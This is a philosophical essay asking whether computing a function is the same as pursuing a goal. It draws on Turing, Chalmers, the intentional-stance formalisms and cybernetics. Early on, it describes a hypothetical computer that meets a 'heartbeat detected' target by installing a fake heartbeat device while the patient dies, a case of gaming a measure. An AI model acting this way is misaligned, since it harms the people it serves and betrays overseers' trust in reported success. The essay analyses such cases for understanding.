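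The mathematician David Spivak reaches a similar conclusion from the history of computing in *Who cares about a computation?* (2026). "Computers" used to be people, often women, who calculated quickly and accurately. Alan Turing worked out what they did: they read a page, erased and wrote on it, turned to another page and kept track of where they were. His model left out why they did it. Some may have cared about the mission, others about their families or mathematics. Spivak doesn't consider this omission a flaw, since Turing was interested in a different problem. When machines took over the calculating, the people who chose the problems and used the results were the ones who still cared.

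Spivak says that present-day computers can pursue goals we give them, and even set themselves subgoals, but don't care about anything. Suppose a computer is in charge of a patient, and success means detecting a heartbeat. It could succeed by installing a device that makes heartbeat sounds while the patient dies. Someone who cared would realise that the measurement no longer had anything to do with the patient and would rush to help. According to Spivak, the carer can do this without a perfect definition of success because they are willing to revise any definition that turns out to be wrong.

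This computer reaches its target set without giving people what they wanted, like the vacuum cleaner that dumps its dirt to collect it again. The example is weaker evidence that machines cannot care, because a better-designed machine could check on the patient in other ways. Spivak agrees that a machine that cares is possible and expects someone to build one, but has no theory yet of what it would need.

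### Can computing explain purpose?

Agüera y Arcas wants to explain purpose as a kind of computing. This explanation becomes circular if we also accept Piccinini's definition of computing, because we would have to know a thing's purpose before we could tell whether it computes. The circularity doesn't prove that computing and purpose are different, but it does mean that neither can explain the other.

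Piccinini's account is not circular in itself, because it explains purposes by survival and other goals of organisms. But this makes purposes more basic than computing, and computers are one of the things that can have them. Rapaport's definition of computing as "Do P" also avoids circularity. Computing could then help to explain purposes, but something else would have to supply the goal G.

Bolender, in *Real Algorithms*, tried to find purposes in nature that could make one output the desired one. Bolender was defending the view that thinking consists of algorithms that transform symbols. This view faces a problem because almost anything seems to follow an algorithm. A stone rolling down a mountain, for example, goes through a series of steps and ends up at the bottom. Bolender proposed that a process truly follows an algorithm only if it goes through the steps *in order to* reach the algorithm's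 end state. The heart's behaviour fits both an algorithm for pumping blood and an algorithm for making thumping sounds, but it follows only the first, because its purpose is not to thump. On this view, following an algorithm always involves a goal, but computing also requires symbols, so the heart follows an algorithm without computing.

The philosopher John Searle objects that purposes like this depend on the observer. We say the heart's function is to pump blood because we value life. If we thought the most important thing in the world was to glorify God by making thumping noises, the noisiest heart would be the best. If Searle is right, whether a process follows an algorithm also depends on our values.

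Mark Bedau, another philosopher, uses clay crystals to argue that natural selection doesn't provide purposes that are independent of values. Some crystals have a structure that helps them dam streams. The streams become shallow pools that dry out, and the wind carries the clay dust to other streams, where more crystals with the same structure grow. The crystals reproduce, vary, inherit features and adapt. Even so, it seems odd to say that the structure is *for* building dams, because the dams aren't good for anything, whereas pumping blood is good for the animal. Bedau concludes that functions require values, and that there must be values in nature. Bolender agrees that functions require values but thinks it more plausible that nature contains neither.

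Bolender answers Searle by replacing the everyday idea of a function with Larry Wright's. In Wright's sense, *Z* is a function of *X* if *X* produces *Z* and *X* is there because it produces *Z*. Pumping blood is a function of hearts, since people have hearts today partly because hearts pumped their ancestors' blood. Lightning causes thunder but doesn't occur because it causes thunder, so thunder is not its function. Bolender accepts that the crystals' dams meet this definition, as does a stick in a stream that stays pinned to a rock by a backwash the stick itself creates.

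This defines purpose without mentioning values or computing, and so avoids the circle, but it no longer explains mistakes. Bolender says that the stick does nothing wrong if it breaks free, and neither does a brain process that departs from its usual function. Wright's idea can therefore pick out an end state, but it can't explain why missing that state would be an error, and the sorting program example requires that explanation.

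### Purposes without a designer

The experiment with self-copying programs from the previous section is a good test of these ideas because nobody designed the programs. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) usually began with 131,072 random 64-byte programs. In this version, ten byte values rather than seven were instructions. They moved two pointers along the tape, added or subtracted one, copied a byte or repeated steps. In each round, or "epoch", the computer joined random pairs of programs and ran each pair. A run stopped after reading 8,192 characters if it hadn't already ended. The researchers did not score the programs or reward them for copying themselves.

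To detect a takeover, the researchers measured how far the collection could be compressed beyond what the frequencies of individual bytes would allow. This measure is close to zero for random bytes and much higher for a collection full of copies. Self-copying programs took over within 16,000 epochs in 40% of 1,000 runs. They also arose when the researchers turned off random mutations, so that only running the programs could change them. One program was the same forwards and backwards, so the reversed copies it made of itself still worked.

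The result depends on the programming language. The researchers saw no self-copying programs in SUBLEQ, a language with very few kinds of instruction, although it allows them. The shortest handwritten ones in similar languages are much longer than those in the other languages.

A later study by an overlapping team changes the explanation of how the first copiers appear. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, developed a test that identifies individual self-copying programs before they spread. The test runs a program against random noise, does the same with its copy, and continues for five generations to see how much survives. The researchers then counted how many programs they had to check, on average, before finding one that copied itself:

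| Method | Programs checked |
|---|---|
| Letting programs interact, as in the original experiment | 5 million |
| Writing completely random programs | 29 million |
| Writing random programs in which about half the bytes are instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the number 64 added to the instruction group | 94,000 |

The number 64 helps because it can set the two pointers exactly one program apart. Interaction was better at finding self-copying programs than generating programs completely at random, but random generation with a better mix of bytes was much better still. The researchers chose the last two mixes themselves, so these figures aren't evidence that blind chance would do as well. But Knierim and colleagues show that interaction isn't an especially powerful way to find self-copiers. Its main role is to let them spread, since a program that never interacts can't overwrite another.

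On Wright's definition, the first self-copying program has no purpose. It appeared by accident, and its ability to copy itself doesn't explain why it is there. Its descendants are there because their ancestors copied themselves, so copying is one of their functions. The first program and a descendant run on the same computer and may have identical code. If they do, they compute the same thing, but only the descendant has a purpose. This is evidence against the identity claim for anyone who accepts Wright's definition.

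The experiment also only partly answers the objection that purposes always need a designer, because people built the computer and included instructions for copying bytes. Searle and Bedau could still reply that the programs are like the clay crystals, which spread without being good for anything.

In an interview for *Could computation connect the origins of life and intelligence?* (Cashin-Garbutt, 2025), Agüera y Arcas made the stronger claim that von Neumann had in effect proved that "in order to replicate, you need to be a computer". Bedau's crystals are a difficult case for this claim because they reproduce and pass on their structure without separate machinery for reading and copying instructions.

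### Users' goals and a system's own

Coal miners used canaries to detect lethal gas. Anderson points out that canaries have this function only in relation to the people who use them for it. The miners had the goal of avoiding the gas, while the canary presumably had goals of its own, such as finding food, which it would have had even if the miners had used an electronic detector instead.

The sorting program has no equivalent of the canary's hunger. Its users want an ordered list, and its designer wanted a program that produces one. Apart from what these people want, there is no reason to prefer *f* to *g*. The same is true of the calculator. When someone says such a program "achieved its goal", the goal usually belongs to a person.

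A self-copying program is an intermediate case. Its tendency to copy itself doesn't depend on what the experimenters want, and it explains why the program exists. In this limited sense, copying is the program's own goal, but the program doesn't care about copying in Spivak's sense. Spivak imagines an AI that looks after the servers it runs on. To care about them, the AI would have to be bothered by damage to them, not just track their condition, and fixing them would have to be an easier way to stop the bother than ignoring the signal. Spivak thinks evolution gave living things feelings that work this way, because organisms with signals that were wrong or easy to override did not last.

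The same program can serve both kinds of goal. In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (2026), random programs evolved on grids for a million epochs, and the researchers gave each niche a polynomial to compute, such as a quadratic. They let programs that computed it correctly interact more often, but never copied a program themselves. Self-copying and the ability to solve the problems consistently emerged together. The researchers wanted correct polynomials and built that preference into the system. They built in no preference for copying, but a program that couldn't copy itself was eventually overwritten, however good it was at polynomials.

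## Does the argument give every system a goal?

The faulty sorting program perfectly meets the specification "sort everything except the last item", and a rock on a hillside perfectly meets the specification "do whatever this rock does". If meeting any specification at all counts as achieving a goal, everything achieves goals, and saying that sorting programs do is uninformative. A similar objection applies to computing, because some philosophers have argued that a rock carries out every computation. If both objections were right, the identity claim would connect two descriptions that fit everything, and we would learn nothing from it about sorting programs in particular. The objection about computing has a fairly good answer, but the one about goals is harder to answer.

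### Does a rock run every program?

In 1988 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary open system implements every finite automaton without inputs. A finite automaton is an abstract machine with a limited number of states and a rule for moving from one state to the next. An open system is one that its surroundings can affect. In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, Chalmers (1996) sets out the argument in detail and replies to it.

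Putnam's own example switches back and forth between two states, but four work just as well. A British traffic light goes from red to red and amber, then to green, then to amber, and back to red. Now watch a rock for eight minutes. Radiation from its surroundings keeps changing it slightly, so it is never in exactly the same physical state twice. Let *r*₁ stand for all the states it passes through in the first minute, *r*₂ for those in the second, and so on, and label them like this:

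| State of the traffic light | States of the rock |
|---|---|
| Red | *r*₁ or *r*₅ |
| Red and amber | *r*₂ or *r*₆ |
| Green | *r*₃ or *r*₇ |
| Amber | *r*₄ or *r*₈ |

Throughout the eight minutes, a "red" state of the rock leads to a "red and amber" state, which leads to a "green" one, just as in the traffic light. If implementation requires only a mapping under which the physical changes match the abstract ones, the rock implements the traffic light. The same method works for any other automaton without inputs. Putnam concluded that computation could not be the basis for a theory of the mind, since a rock would then have a mind too.

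Chalmers objects that implementation depends on what a system *would* do as well as what it did. If a hailstone had hit the rock in the third minute, the rock might have entered a state with no label, whereas a working traffic light goes from red and amber to green in any weather. An automaton may also have states that a particular run never reaches, such as an emergency state that always leads to red. The table matches no state of the rock to the emergency state, so the rock doesn't implement the whole automaton. Chalmers doesn't rely on "*r*₁ or *r*₅" being an unnatural state of a rock, because it is hard to draw an objective line between natural and unnatural states.

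Chalmers then shows that a rock with a clock and a dial would avoid both problems. The clock is a part that reliably goes through a sequence of states, and the dial is a part that stays in whatever position someone puts it in. Radioactive decay might serve as the clock, and marks on the surface as the dial. The clock's states with the dial at 1 can represent the ordinary run, and its states with the dial at 2 can represent a run that starts from the emergency state. Any system with a clock and a dial therefore implements every automaton without inputs. Chalmers accepts this result and attributes it to the automata's lack of inputs. Without inputs, each state can lead to only one other, so an automaton can only follow a fixed path that ends in a loop.

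Inputs allow the same state to lead to different next states. For example, if a traffic light stays green until a pedestrian presses a button, its next state depends on the button as well as on its current state. A rock that goes through its states in a fixed order would do so whether or not anyone pressed a button. Putnam agreed that to implement an automaton with inputs and outputs, a system must produce the right outputs for its inputs, but he argued that nothing more was needed.

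Chalmers thinks this is nearly true of simple automata. Suppose one machine outputs zero for every number, and another works out whether the number is prime and then outputs zero either way. If the first machine also has a dial and keeps a record of all its inputs, there is a mapping under which it implements the second. Chalmers finds this counterintuitive but sees no way to avoid it as long as each state of an automaton is a single item with no internal structure.

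He solves this by dividing each state into components. In a "combinatorial state automaton", each component changes according to its own rule and must correspond to a separate region of the physical system. A computer that is sorting 3, 1, 2 might hold the three numbers in three memory cells. If the second cell had held a 5 instead, the computer would have had to continue as its algorithm requires for 3, 5, 2. A rock could meet these requirements only if every region kept a record of the earlier states of all the others. With three regions, the records would triple in length at every step. After 100 steps they would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as long, and the rock would soon have to be larger than the known universe to hold them.

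Such a gigantic fake is still logically possible, and Chalmers would like to exclude it, perhaps by requiring a uniform mechanism behind each transition. The rule about separate regions may also be too strict, since real computers with virtual memory move data from place to place. Even so, the account shows that ordinary rocks don't run every program.

In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) replies to Chalmers by defending a weaker conclusion than Putnam's, that over a finite period every open system implements the *trace* of an automaton's run. A trace is the series of states that the automaton passes through on one occasion. Even if this is right, it gives little support to the claim about functions, because which function a system computes depends partly on what it would have done with other inputs. A rock may match the trace of a program sorting 3, 1, 2, and a film of the program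 running does too, but neither can sort 2, 3, 1.

### Does computing depend on an observer?

Chalmers gives observers a small role: most systems implement several automata, and people choose which of them to talk about, but the choice doesn't affect whether a description is accurate. Dewhurst gives observers a larger role, since he thinks a mechanism's function depends on what someone is trying to explain. His view implies that almost every physical system computes something. In *Against Computational Perspectivalism*, Coelho Mollo calls this "limited pancomputationalism" and distinguishes it from the unlimited version, on which every system computes everything. Only the unlimited version makes computing trivial. On the limited version, a lamp might compute the identity function, whose output is the same as its input, without also computing what a word processor does.

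Coelho Mollo argues that even the limited version follows only if any individual's interests count as a perspective. The perspective of a whole science is more demanding, because it includes shared theories, methods and standards of explanation. The philosopher Schweizer suggests that a good computational description should teach us something new, and that the system it describes should be versatile and reliable. The lamp is reliable but not versatile. Describing a stomach's inputs and outputs as a computation would add little to what we already know about digestion.

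Coelho Mollo still rejects the view that computing depends on perspectives, arguing that it faces problems on either of two readings. If a perspective only helps scientists notice facts that hold anyway, the view turns into an existing one, either Chalmers's, on which computing is a kind of causal structure, or Piccinini's, on which it is a teleological function. (Coelho Mollo prefers Piccinini's, because a causal structure cannot succeed or fail, and so cannot miscompute.) If instead nothing computes apart from someone's perspective, it is hard to explain why computational descriptions are so useful in studying brains. This reading also rules out a leading theory in cognitive science, on which people can observe and interpret things partly because their brains compute. If a brain computed only because an observer saw it that way, computing could not explain how there came to be observers.

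The circularity argument is a problem only for people who think that observing involves computing. Coelho Mollo replies that philosophers should leave that question to experiments. The argument also leads back to objective teleological functions, which Searle and others doubt, and Coelho Mollo claims only to have shifted the burden of proof. In *The Nature of Physical Computation*, Shagrir (2022) thinks that scientists can discover what a system computes even if computing isn't objective in a strong sense, and that we can accept a modest pancomputationalism. None of these views implies that a rock sorts lists, so "this system computes the sorting function" is a substantial claim.

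### A goal for every behaviour

Chalmers kept computation from being trivial by considering what a system would do in other circumstances, but the same approach doesn't work for goals. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) assume that a theorist knows how a system would respond to every possible sequence of inputs, and they still find a goal that fits each system. The "intentional stance" is Daniel Dennett's name for explaining a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. McGregor and colleagues study as-if goals, which fit the behaviour whether or not the system has them in any further sense, and they take no position on whether a thermostat is a true agent. The proofs are in the companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025).

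They represent a system by a *transducer*, which consists of the probabilities of its possible next outputs and a rule for which transducer it becomes after giving an output and receiving an input. For example, a thermostat that has switched the heating off is a transducer that outputs "off" with certainty. If it receives a reading of 18 degrees, it becomes one that outputs "on". It still outputs "on" at 20 degrees and changes back at 22. This describes everything the thermostat would do without mentioning its bimetallic strip. In this framework, a policy is a transducer from sensor readings to actions.

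A *teleo-environment* is a transducer in the opposite direction. It receives actions and gives sensor readings, and at each step it also gives a signal that is either "success" or "nothing". The system never receives this signal. Let *S*(*p*, *E*) be the probability that policy *p* brings about at least one success in the teleo-environment *E*. Then *p* is optimal for *E* when

*S*(*p*, *E*) ≥ *S*(*q*, *E*) for every policy *q*.

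If *p* is strictly better than every other policy, it is uniquely optimal. The teleo-environment combines the goal and the beliefs that the theorist attributes to the system, and it doesn't have to resemble the system's real surroundings.

The first result is that every policy is optimal for some teleo-environment. One example is the environment that McGregor and colleagues call "doom", in which success never happens. Every policy there has zero probability of success, so every policy is optimal, including a rock's. This is a goal in name only, like one that every outcome satisfies.

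Unique optimality excludes ties like this, but it is still too broad to pick out a special group of goal-directed systems. The second result is that a policy is uniquely optimal for some teleo-environment exactly when it is deterministic, meaning that it never leaves anything to chance. The proof builds a test around whatever the system already does. As long as the system does exactly what *p* would do, the environment gives a random sensor reading at each step and signals success with probability 3/4. The first time the system does anything else, the environment turns into doom.

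The policy *p* is certain to succeed eventually, because the chance that it has had no success after *n* steps is (1/4)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero. Any other policy has some chance of failing. If its first action is wrong, it gets only one signal, so its probability of success is 3/4. Suppose instead that there are eight possible readings, and a policy differs from *p* only in its second action, and only after one of those readings. It fails if it gets that reading and neither of the first two signals is a success. The probability of this is 1/8 × 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/128, so the policy does slightly worse than *p*. The readings have to be random so that every possible input has a chance of coming up. Otherwise a policy could do anything in response to the missing inputs without lowering its score.

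A policy that leaves something to chance cannot be uniquely optimal, because its probability of success is an average. If it behaves like policy *q* with probability *a* and like policy *r* the rest of the time, its score is

*a* × *S*(*q*, *E*) + (1 − *a*) × *S*(*r*, *E*).

A policy that chooses at random can be optimal, but it is never the only optimal one. Suppose a robot tosses a coin to decide whether to go left or right, and going left succeeds 70% of the time and going right 50%. Tossing the coin succeeds 60% of the time, so always going left would be better. If left and right were equally good, tossing the coin would do as well as always going left or always going right, but no better. Similarly, Dijkstra's program for finding the largest number in 7, 3, 7 may stop at either 7 and achieves its goal both ways, but a program that always stopped at the first 7 would achieve it too.

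Limited memory creates an exception. An absent-minded driver wants to leave the motorway at the second exit but cannot remember whether any exits have gone by. Always continuing and always turning off both fail. If the driver continues with probability *c* at each exit, the chance of leaving at the second one is *c*(1 − *c*), which is highest when *c* is 1/2. Among policies that use no memory, tossing a fair coin at every exit is therefore the only optimal choice, although it works just a quarter of the time. The averaging argument doesn't apply, because it would require the driver to toss the coin once and remember the result.

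McGregor and colleagues call their second result "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'". If any goal is allowed, every deterministic system behaves in the best way to achieve some goal, including the thermostat, the calculator and the faulty sorting program. Checking for such behaviour therefore can't show whether a deterministic system is an agent. The goals that fit a given system may also have little in common. In classic decision theory, by contrast, a person's preferences fix the numbers that measure how much they value each outcome, apart from simple changes such as a change of scale.

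### Naming the goal is no shorter than writing the table

A small example illustrates how little such a goal adds. Suppose a device receives a whole number from 0 to 7 and outputs either 0 or 1. There are two possible outputs for each of the eight inputs, so there are 2⁸ = 256 functions it could compute. One of them outputs 1 when the number is prime:

| Input | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
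| Output | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The outputs form the string 00110101, so writing out the table takes eight bits. The goal that exactly matches this device is to produce the table's output for each input. There are 256 goals of this kind, one for each function, so picking one also takes eight bits. The goal and the table can each be worked out from the other.

"Say whether the number is prime" is shorter than a list of outputs for someone who knows what primes are, but it describes the function as briefly as it describes the goal. The phrase is shorter because the outputs follow a pattern, and most lists of outputs have no such pattern. Only 255 strings are shorter than eight bits, counting the empty one, so no code can give each of the 256 functions its own name shorter than its eight-bit list of outputs.

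The device also achieves looser goals, which allow either output for some inputs. For example, a goal might require the right output for every number except 0. For each of the eight inputs, a goal can either require the device's actual output or allow both, so the device achieves 2⁸ = 256 different goals. One of these allows any output for every input. Only the strictest goal, which requires the actual output for every input, determines the whole table, and it merely restates that table.

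### Preferences that behaviour cannot reveal

The same problem arises for people. Researchers would like AI systems to learn what people want by watching what they do. This would be hard even if people always chose the best way to get what they wanted, and they also make mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat a person's behaviour as the result of a hidden reward function and a hidden planner. The reward function gives a score to each action in each state. The planner turns the reward function into a policy, and includes all the person's biases and limitations. An observer who knows the whole policy still has to work out both the reward function and the planner.

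Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function fits any policy, given a suitable planner. The proof takes one line, because for any policy there is a planner that produces it whatever the reward. So a reward of 0 for every action fits any behaviour. Any behaviour also fits a reward of 1 for whatever the person actually does and 0 for anything else, paired with a planner that takes the action with the highest score. The reverse works too, with a reward that gives the actual action the lowest score and a planner that takes the action with the lowest score.

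In the primes example, the reward of 1 for the actual output restates the table, which takes eight bits. The zero reward takes almost no bits to write down, but its planner must then contain the table, so the eight bits are in the planner instead of the goal.

Under either the zero reward or the reward of 1 for the action actually taken, the person never does worse than they could have done. The same would be true of the faulty sorting program, whose "goal" would be to leave out the last item. Unlike an ordinary goal, a goal that an observer infers from behaviour in this way cannot go unmet.

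Choosing the simplest explanation, as Occam's razor recommends, does not rule out the zero reward. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Any pair that fits the policy is enough to reconstruct it, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy. The zero reward and its planner can be built from the policy with a few extra lines of code, so they are about as simple as any explanation can be.

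We also can't tell what someone wants from its opposite by choosing the simplest description of their behavior. Suppose a chess player wants to win and plays fairly well. A player who wants to lose, but whose planner reverses every preference before acting on it, would make the same moves. A program that describes the second player is only slightly longer, because it needs just two extra minus signs, one on the preferences and one in the planner.

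Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the correct explanation is probably more complicated than the trivial ones, because it has to describe people's biases in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for things, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic planner would have to include both facts. This claim is a conjecture supported by examples. The proofs about simplicity assume a "reasonable" programming language, since the correct explanation could have a very short name in a contrived one.

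Yet people regularly work out what others want, and they often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions that they didn't learn from behaviour alone, such as which preferences are likely and what counts as a mistake. If a chess player leaves their queen undefended and then groans, we assume they wanted to keep it. For the sorting program, the users and designers can tell us what they wanted. Their answers settle which goal is relevant, but they depend on people, as the specification did.

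### Which goals should count?

The theorem about deterministic systems is correct, but it relies on great freedom in choosing the goal. The theorist can also invent the environment, including one in which a single unusual action causes permanent failure. McGregor and colleagues point out that researchers who learn preferences from behaviour usually know the environment and only have to infer the goal.

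Fixing the environment and allowing only goals about outcomes can greatly reduce the number of policies that are uniquely optimal for some goal. Suppose an hour of heating makes a cold room comfortable and any other room too warm. Without heating, a cold room stays cold and any other room ends up comfortable. A thermostat that responds only to whether the room is cold, comfortable or too warm could follow eight different policies. If a goal has to be a fixed set of room states to reach after an hour, only two of the eight are uniquely optimal for any goal. One heats the room only when it is cold, and its goal is a comfortable room. The other heats the room only when it is not cold, and its goal is a room that is cold or too warm.

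A thermostat might heat cold rooms and comfortable rooms but not rooms that are too warm. For heating to be the only right action in a comfortable room, the target set must include "too warm" and exclude "comfortable". For leaving the heat off to be the only right action in a room that is too warm, the set must include "comfortable" and exclude "too warm". No set can do both, so no goal of this kind picks out the policy, even though the policy is deterministic. A theorist can still find a goal for it by allowing goals about the thermostat's own actions, such as "heat the room in exactly these cases", but that goal only restates the policy.

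McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework identifies which goals and beliefs are consistent with a system's behaviour but has no way to rank them. They suspect that it will "rarely if ever be fruitful" to explain a real agent's behaviour by attributing to it the belief that it must act exactly as it does or fail. Dennett thought that the intentional stance is much more useful for some systems than for others, and the framework doesn't yet capture this. Accounting for limits on memory and computing power might help, since the absent-minded driver's coin toss makes sense only for someone who forgets. Measures that rank goal-based descriptions could also help.

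The framework also ignores how a system represents its goals and beliefs. For example, a person may believe that a jar holds seven biscuits without believing that the number of biscuits squared is 49, although the two claims are true in the same situations. A theorist who looks only at behaviour and the states of the world cannot tell these two beliefs apart. According to McGregor and colleagues, the difference could help explain patterns of delay and error.

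Almost any goal can fit at the start, but the theorist is not entirely free afterwards. If a policy is optimal for a teleo-environment now, then after the system acts and receives a reading, its new policy is optimal for an updated version of the same teleo-environment. The theorist can therefore keep attributing the same goal and revise the system's beliefs by the rules of probability, but the update has to assume that the system has not yet succeeded. Suppose that a system has a 90% chance of having just succeeded but can't tell whether it did. Action A would bring a second success if it did, and action B would bring the first if it didn't. The system should still choose B, because a second success adds nothing.

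Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, add a stricter condition that depends on the system's internal states. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a problem in which an agent has to act without seeing the whole state of its surroundings.) They assign a belief to each internal state of a machine. When an input moves the machine to a new state, the new belief must follow from the old belief and the input by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on new evidence. For example, if an input leaves the internal state unchanged, the theorist can't say that the machine's belief changed. The machine's actions must also be the best ones given its beliefs and goal.

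Like Chalmers's solution for computing, this makes a description harder to satisfy by requiring it to match what happens inside the system. But Biehl and Virgo require the beliefs only to be consistent, not true, so a machine can qualify even if its supposed beliefs have nothing to do with its real surroundings. McGregor and colleagues add that an earlier version of this approach, which covered only beliefs, had fairly weak conditions, and that any system meeting them had more than one interpretation.

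## Must a system correct its course to be pursuing a goal?

Many philosophers and engineers have thought that correcting for disturbances separates pursuing a goal from merely ending in the right state. If somebody opens a window on a cold night, a thermostat switches the heating on and the room warms up again. A heater on a timer may keep the room comfortable on most nights, but it runs for the same hours whether or not the window is open. A theorist can invent a goal to fit almost any behaviour, but it is harder to name the goal in advance and show that the system still reaches it when something gets in the way. If pursuing a goal requires this kind of correction, a program that always produces ordered lists might still not be pursuing one.

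### Purpose as negative feedback

The modern version of this view comes from *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), a short paper by the physiologist Rosenblueth, the mathematician Wiener and the engineer Bigelow. They tried to define purpose by how a thing behaves, without looking at how it is built. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the paper grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The paper became a founding text of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

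The three count any change in a thing relative to its surroundings as behaviour. Behaviour is active if the thing supplies the energy, which a thrown stone does not. Active behaviour is purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". A goal is a final condition in which the thing stands in a definite relation to something else. They deny that all machines are purposeful. A clock's designer had a purpose, but the clock's movement doesn't lead to any final condition. A gun can serve a purpose, but it works just as well when someone fires it at random. A torpedo that homes in on a ship is purposeful, because reaching a target is part of how it works.

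The torpedo relies on negative feedback, in which a system's error (the gap between its present state and its goal) controls what it does next so that the error shrinks. *The Engineering of Purpose*, a chapter of the book *The Things We Do*, explains this with a toilet tank. After a flush, a float falls with the water and opens a valve. The tank then fills until the rising float closes the valve. If a light press of the lever lets out only some of the water, the tank still refills to the same level.

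Rosenblueth and colleagues allow that some purposeful movements are not corrected along the way. A snake strikes at a frog too fast for its eyes to guide its muscles during the strike. They call the strike purposeful but not "teleological", a word they reserve for purposeful behaviour controlled by continuing feedback. Yet they also write that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, since it needs some signal from the goal at some time. The two statements are consistent only if seeing the frog before the strike counts as feedback, which stretches the meaning of the word. The strike itself is close to computing a function, since it takes the frog's position as input and produces a movement that nothing afterwards changes.

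Feedback can also make things worse. Suppose a machine is steering towards a light and is *e* centimetres off course. If it corrects by *k* times the error at each step, the new error is

(1 − *k*)*e*.

When *k* is 1/2, an error of 8 shrinks to 4, then 2, then 1. When *k* is 2.5, the machine overshoots, and the error goes from 8 to −12, then 18, then −27. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe a light-seeking machine with this fault and compare it to a patient with disease of the cerebellum, a part of the brain, trying to drink a glass of water. The patient's hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth, and the water spills. The patient was trying to drink all along, so a system can have a goal and a feedback loop and still fail.

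### Taylor's objections and the reply

Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, thought these definitions were far too broad. By their definition of behaviour, a motionless object "behaves" when other things move around it. The criterion for purpose seemed just as broad, because it would cover a torpedo that a ship pulled in by a cable attached to its nose. The torpedo would reach the ship, and the cable would straighten its path whenever a wave pushed it aside. The 1943 paper partly answers this objection, because it would class the towed torpedo as passive on the grounds that the ship supplies the energy. But that answer doesn't cover a torpedo that slides along a taut wire under its own power, which seems no more purposeful.

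Rosenblueth and Wiener replied to Taylor the same year in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*. *The Engineering of Purpose* quotes their example of a car following a man along a road in order to run him down. They asked what important difference it would make to an analysis of the car's behaviour if mechanical sense organs and controls steered it instead of a human driver. They also denied that a machine's goal has to be its designer's. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, reports their example of a weapon that turns out to seek and kill innocent people, contrary to its designer's intentions.

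Taylor accepted that the reply had cleared up some difficulties but still thought that a purpose requires a desire and a belief, even if the agent isn't conscious of them. Taylor argued that without these, we can only say which result of a machine's behaviour is its goal by bringing in human purposes.

The car example shows that the man should get out of the way of both cars, but not that the cars have the same goal. Suppose the mechanical car follows anything red, and the man is wearing a red coat. If he throws the coat into a field, the mechanical car turns into the field, while the driver keeps following the man. This supports Taylor's warning against naming the goal too quickly. It also suggests how a behaviourist could respond, since a well-chosen disturbance revealed the difference through the cars' behaviour alone.

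### Nagel's two marks

The philosopher Ernest Nagel looked for a general test. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, explains that in 1977 Nagel compared accounts of goal-directedness based on intentions, on internal programs and on the way a system's parts are organised, and defended the last. Nagel's test has two marks, which Tugby defines roughly as follows:

- Plasticity: the system reaches the outcome from different starting points or by different routes.
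- Persistence: when a disturbance within some range would prevent the outcome, the system makes changes that compensate for it.

A falcon hunting in a field has both, since it can start from anywhere and changes course when its prey does. The system that keeps mammals' blood at about 90% water also has both. If an animal drinks or sweats, the kidneys change how fast they remove water, the muscles change how fast they release it, and the concentration returns to normal.

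The biologist Ernst Mayr argued instead that a process has a goal because an evolved program, such as a set of instructions in DNA, guides it to an endpoint. In his view, feedback only makes the process more precise. Nagel answered that the knee reflex also follows a program but doesn't seem to be directed at a goal. A sorting program follows instructions that lead to a fixed result, so apart from its requirement that the program evolved, Mayr's account fits the identity claim much better than Nagel's does.

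Testing for persistence can also show what a system is regulating. Okasha discusses Larry Wright's example of plankton that move up and down in the water during the day. Experiments with artificial light show that the plankton keep the light around them roughly constant, so constant light is the goal of the behaviour. But the behaviour probably evolved because of a benefit that goes along with the light level, such as avoiding predators. What a system regulates can therefore differ from its teleological function.

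The standard problem for Nagel is a marble in a bowl. It reaches the bottom from any side, and if you push it away it rolls back, so it has both marks, but hardly anyone would say that it has a goal. Nagel admitted that without a further condition almost every process would be goal-directed and the concept would be useless. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, goes through six possible conditions and finds a problem with each:

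| Added condition | Why it fails |
|---|---|
| At least two independent variables govern the system | A pendulum on a rubber band passes, because temperature changes the band's length |
| At least two independent forces restore the system | A pendulum with a steel bob above a magnet passes, because gravity and magnetism both pull it back |
| The restoring forces are also coordinated | The blood system fails, because the kidneys and muscles each respond separately to the water in the blood |
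| The restoring forces are independent of the disturbing ones | Most genuine cases fail, because their restoring forces have to match the disturbances |
| The system's own structure creates that match | The marble passes, because the match disappears if someone shatters the bowl |
| The link between disturbance and correction is not simple or direct | A pendulum passes if its length depends on the traffic on the Golden Gate Bridge |

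Nagel defended the condition about the system's own structure with the example of James Watt's steam engine governor. When the engine speeds up, two spinning metal balls swing outwards and reduce the steam, which slows the engine down. If someone disconnects the governor, the engine can run at any speed whatever the position of the balls. But as the shattered bowl shows, the same is true of many systems that nobody would call goal-directed.

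Bedau concludes that the marble lacks value, not complexity, which is consistent with his argument about clay crystals. An animal could keep its balance using a marble-like object in a bowl-like organ. The object would move exactly as the marble does, but its movement would be good for the animal and contribute to the animal's goal of staying upright. If this is right, no amount of course correction is enough for a system to be pursuing a goal. The example is persuasive about the organ but less so about value in general, because the animal already has goals as well as interests.

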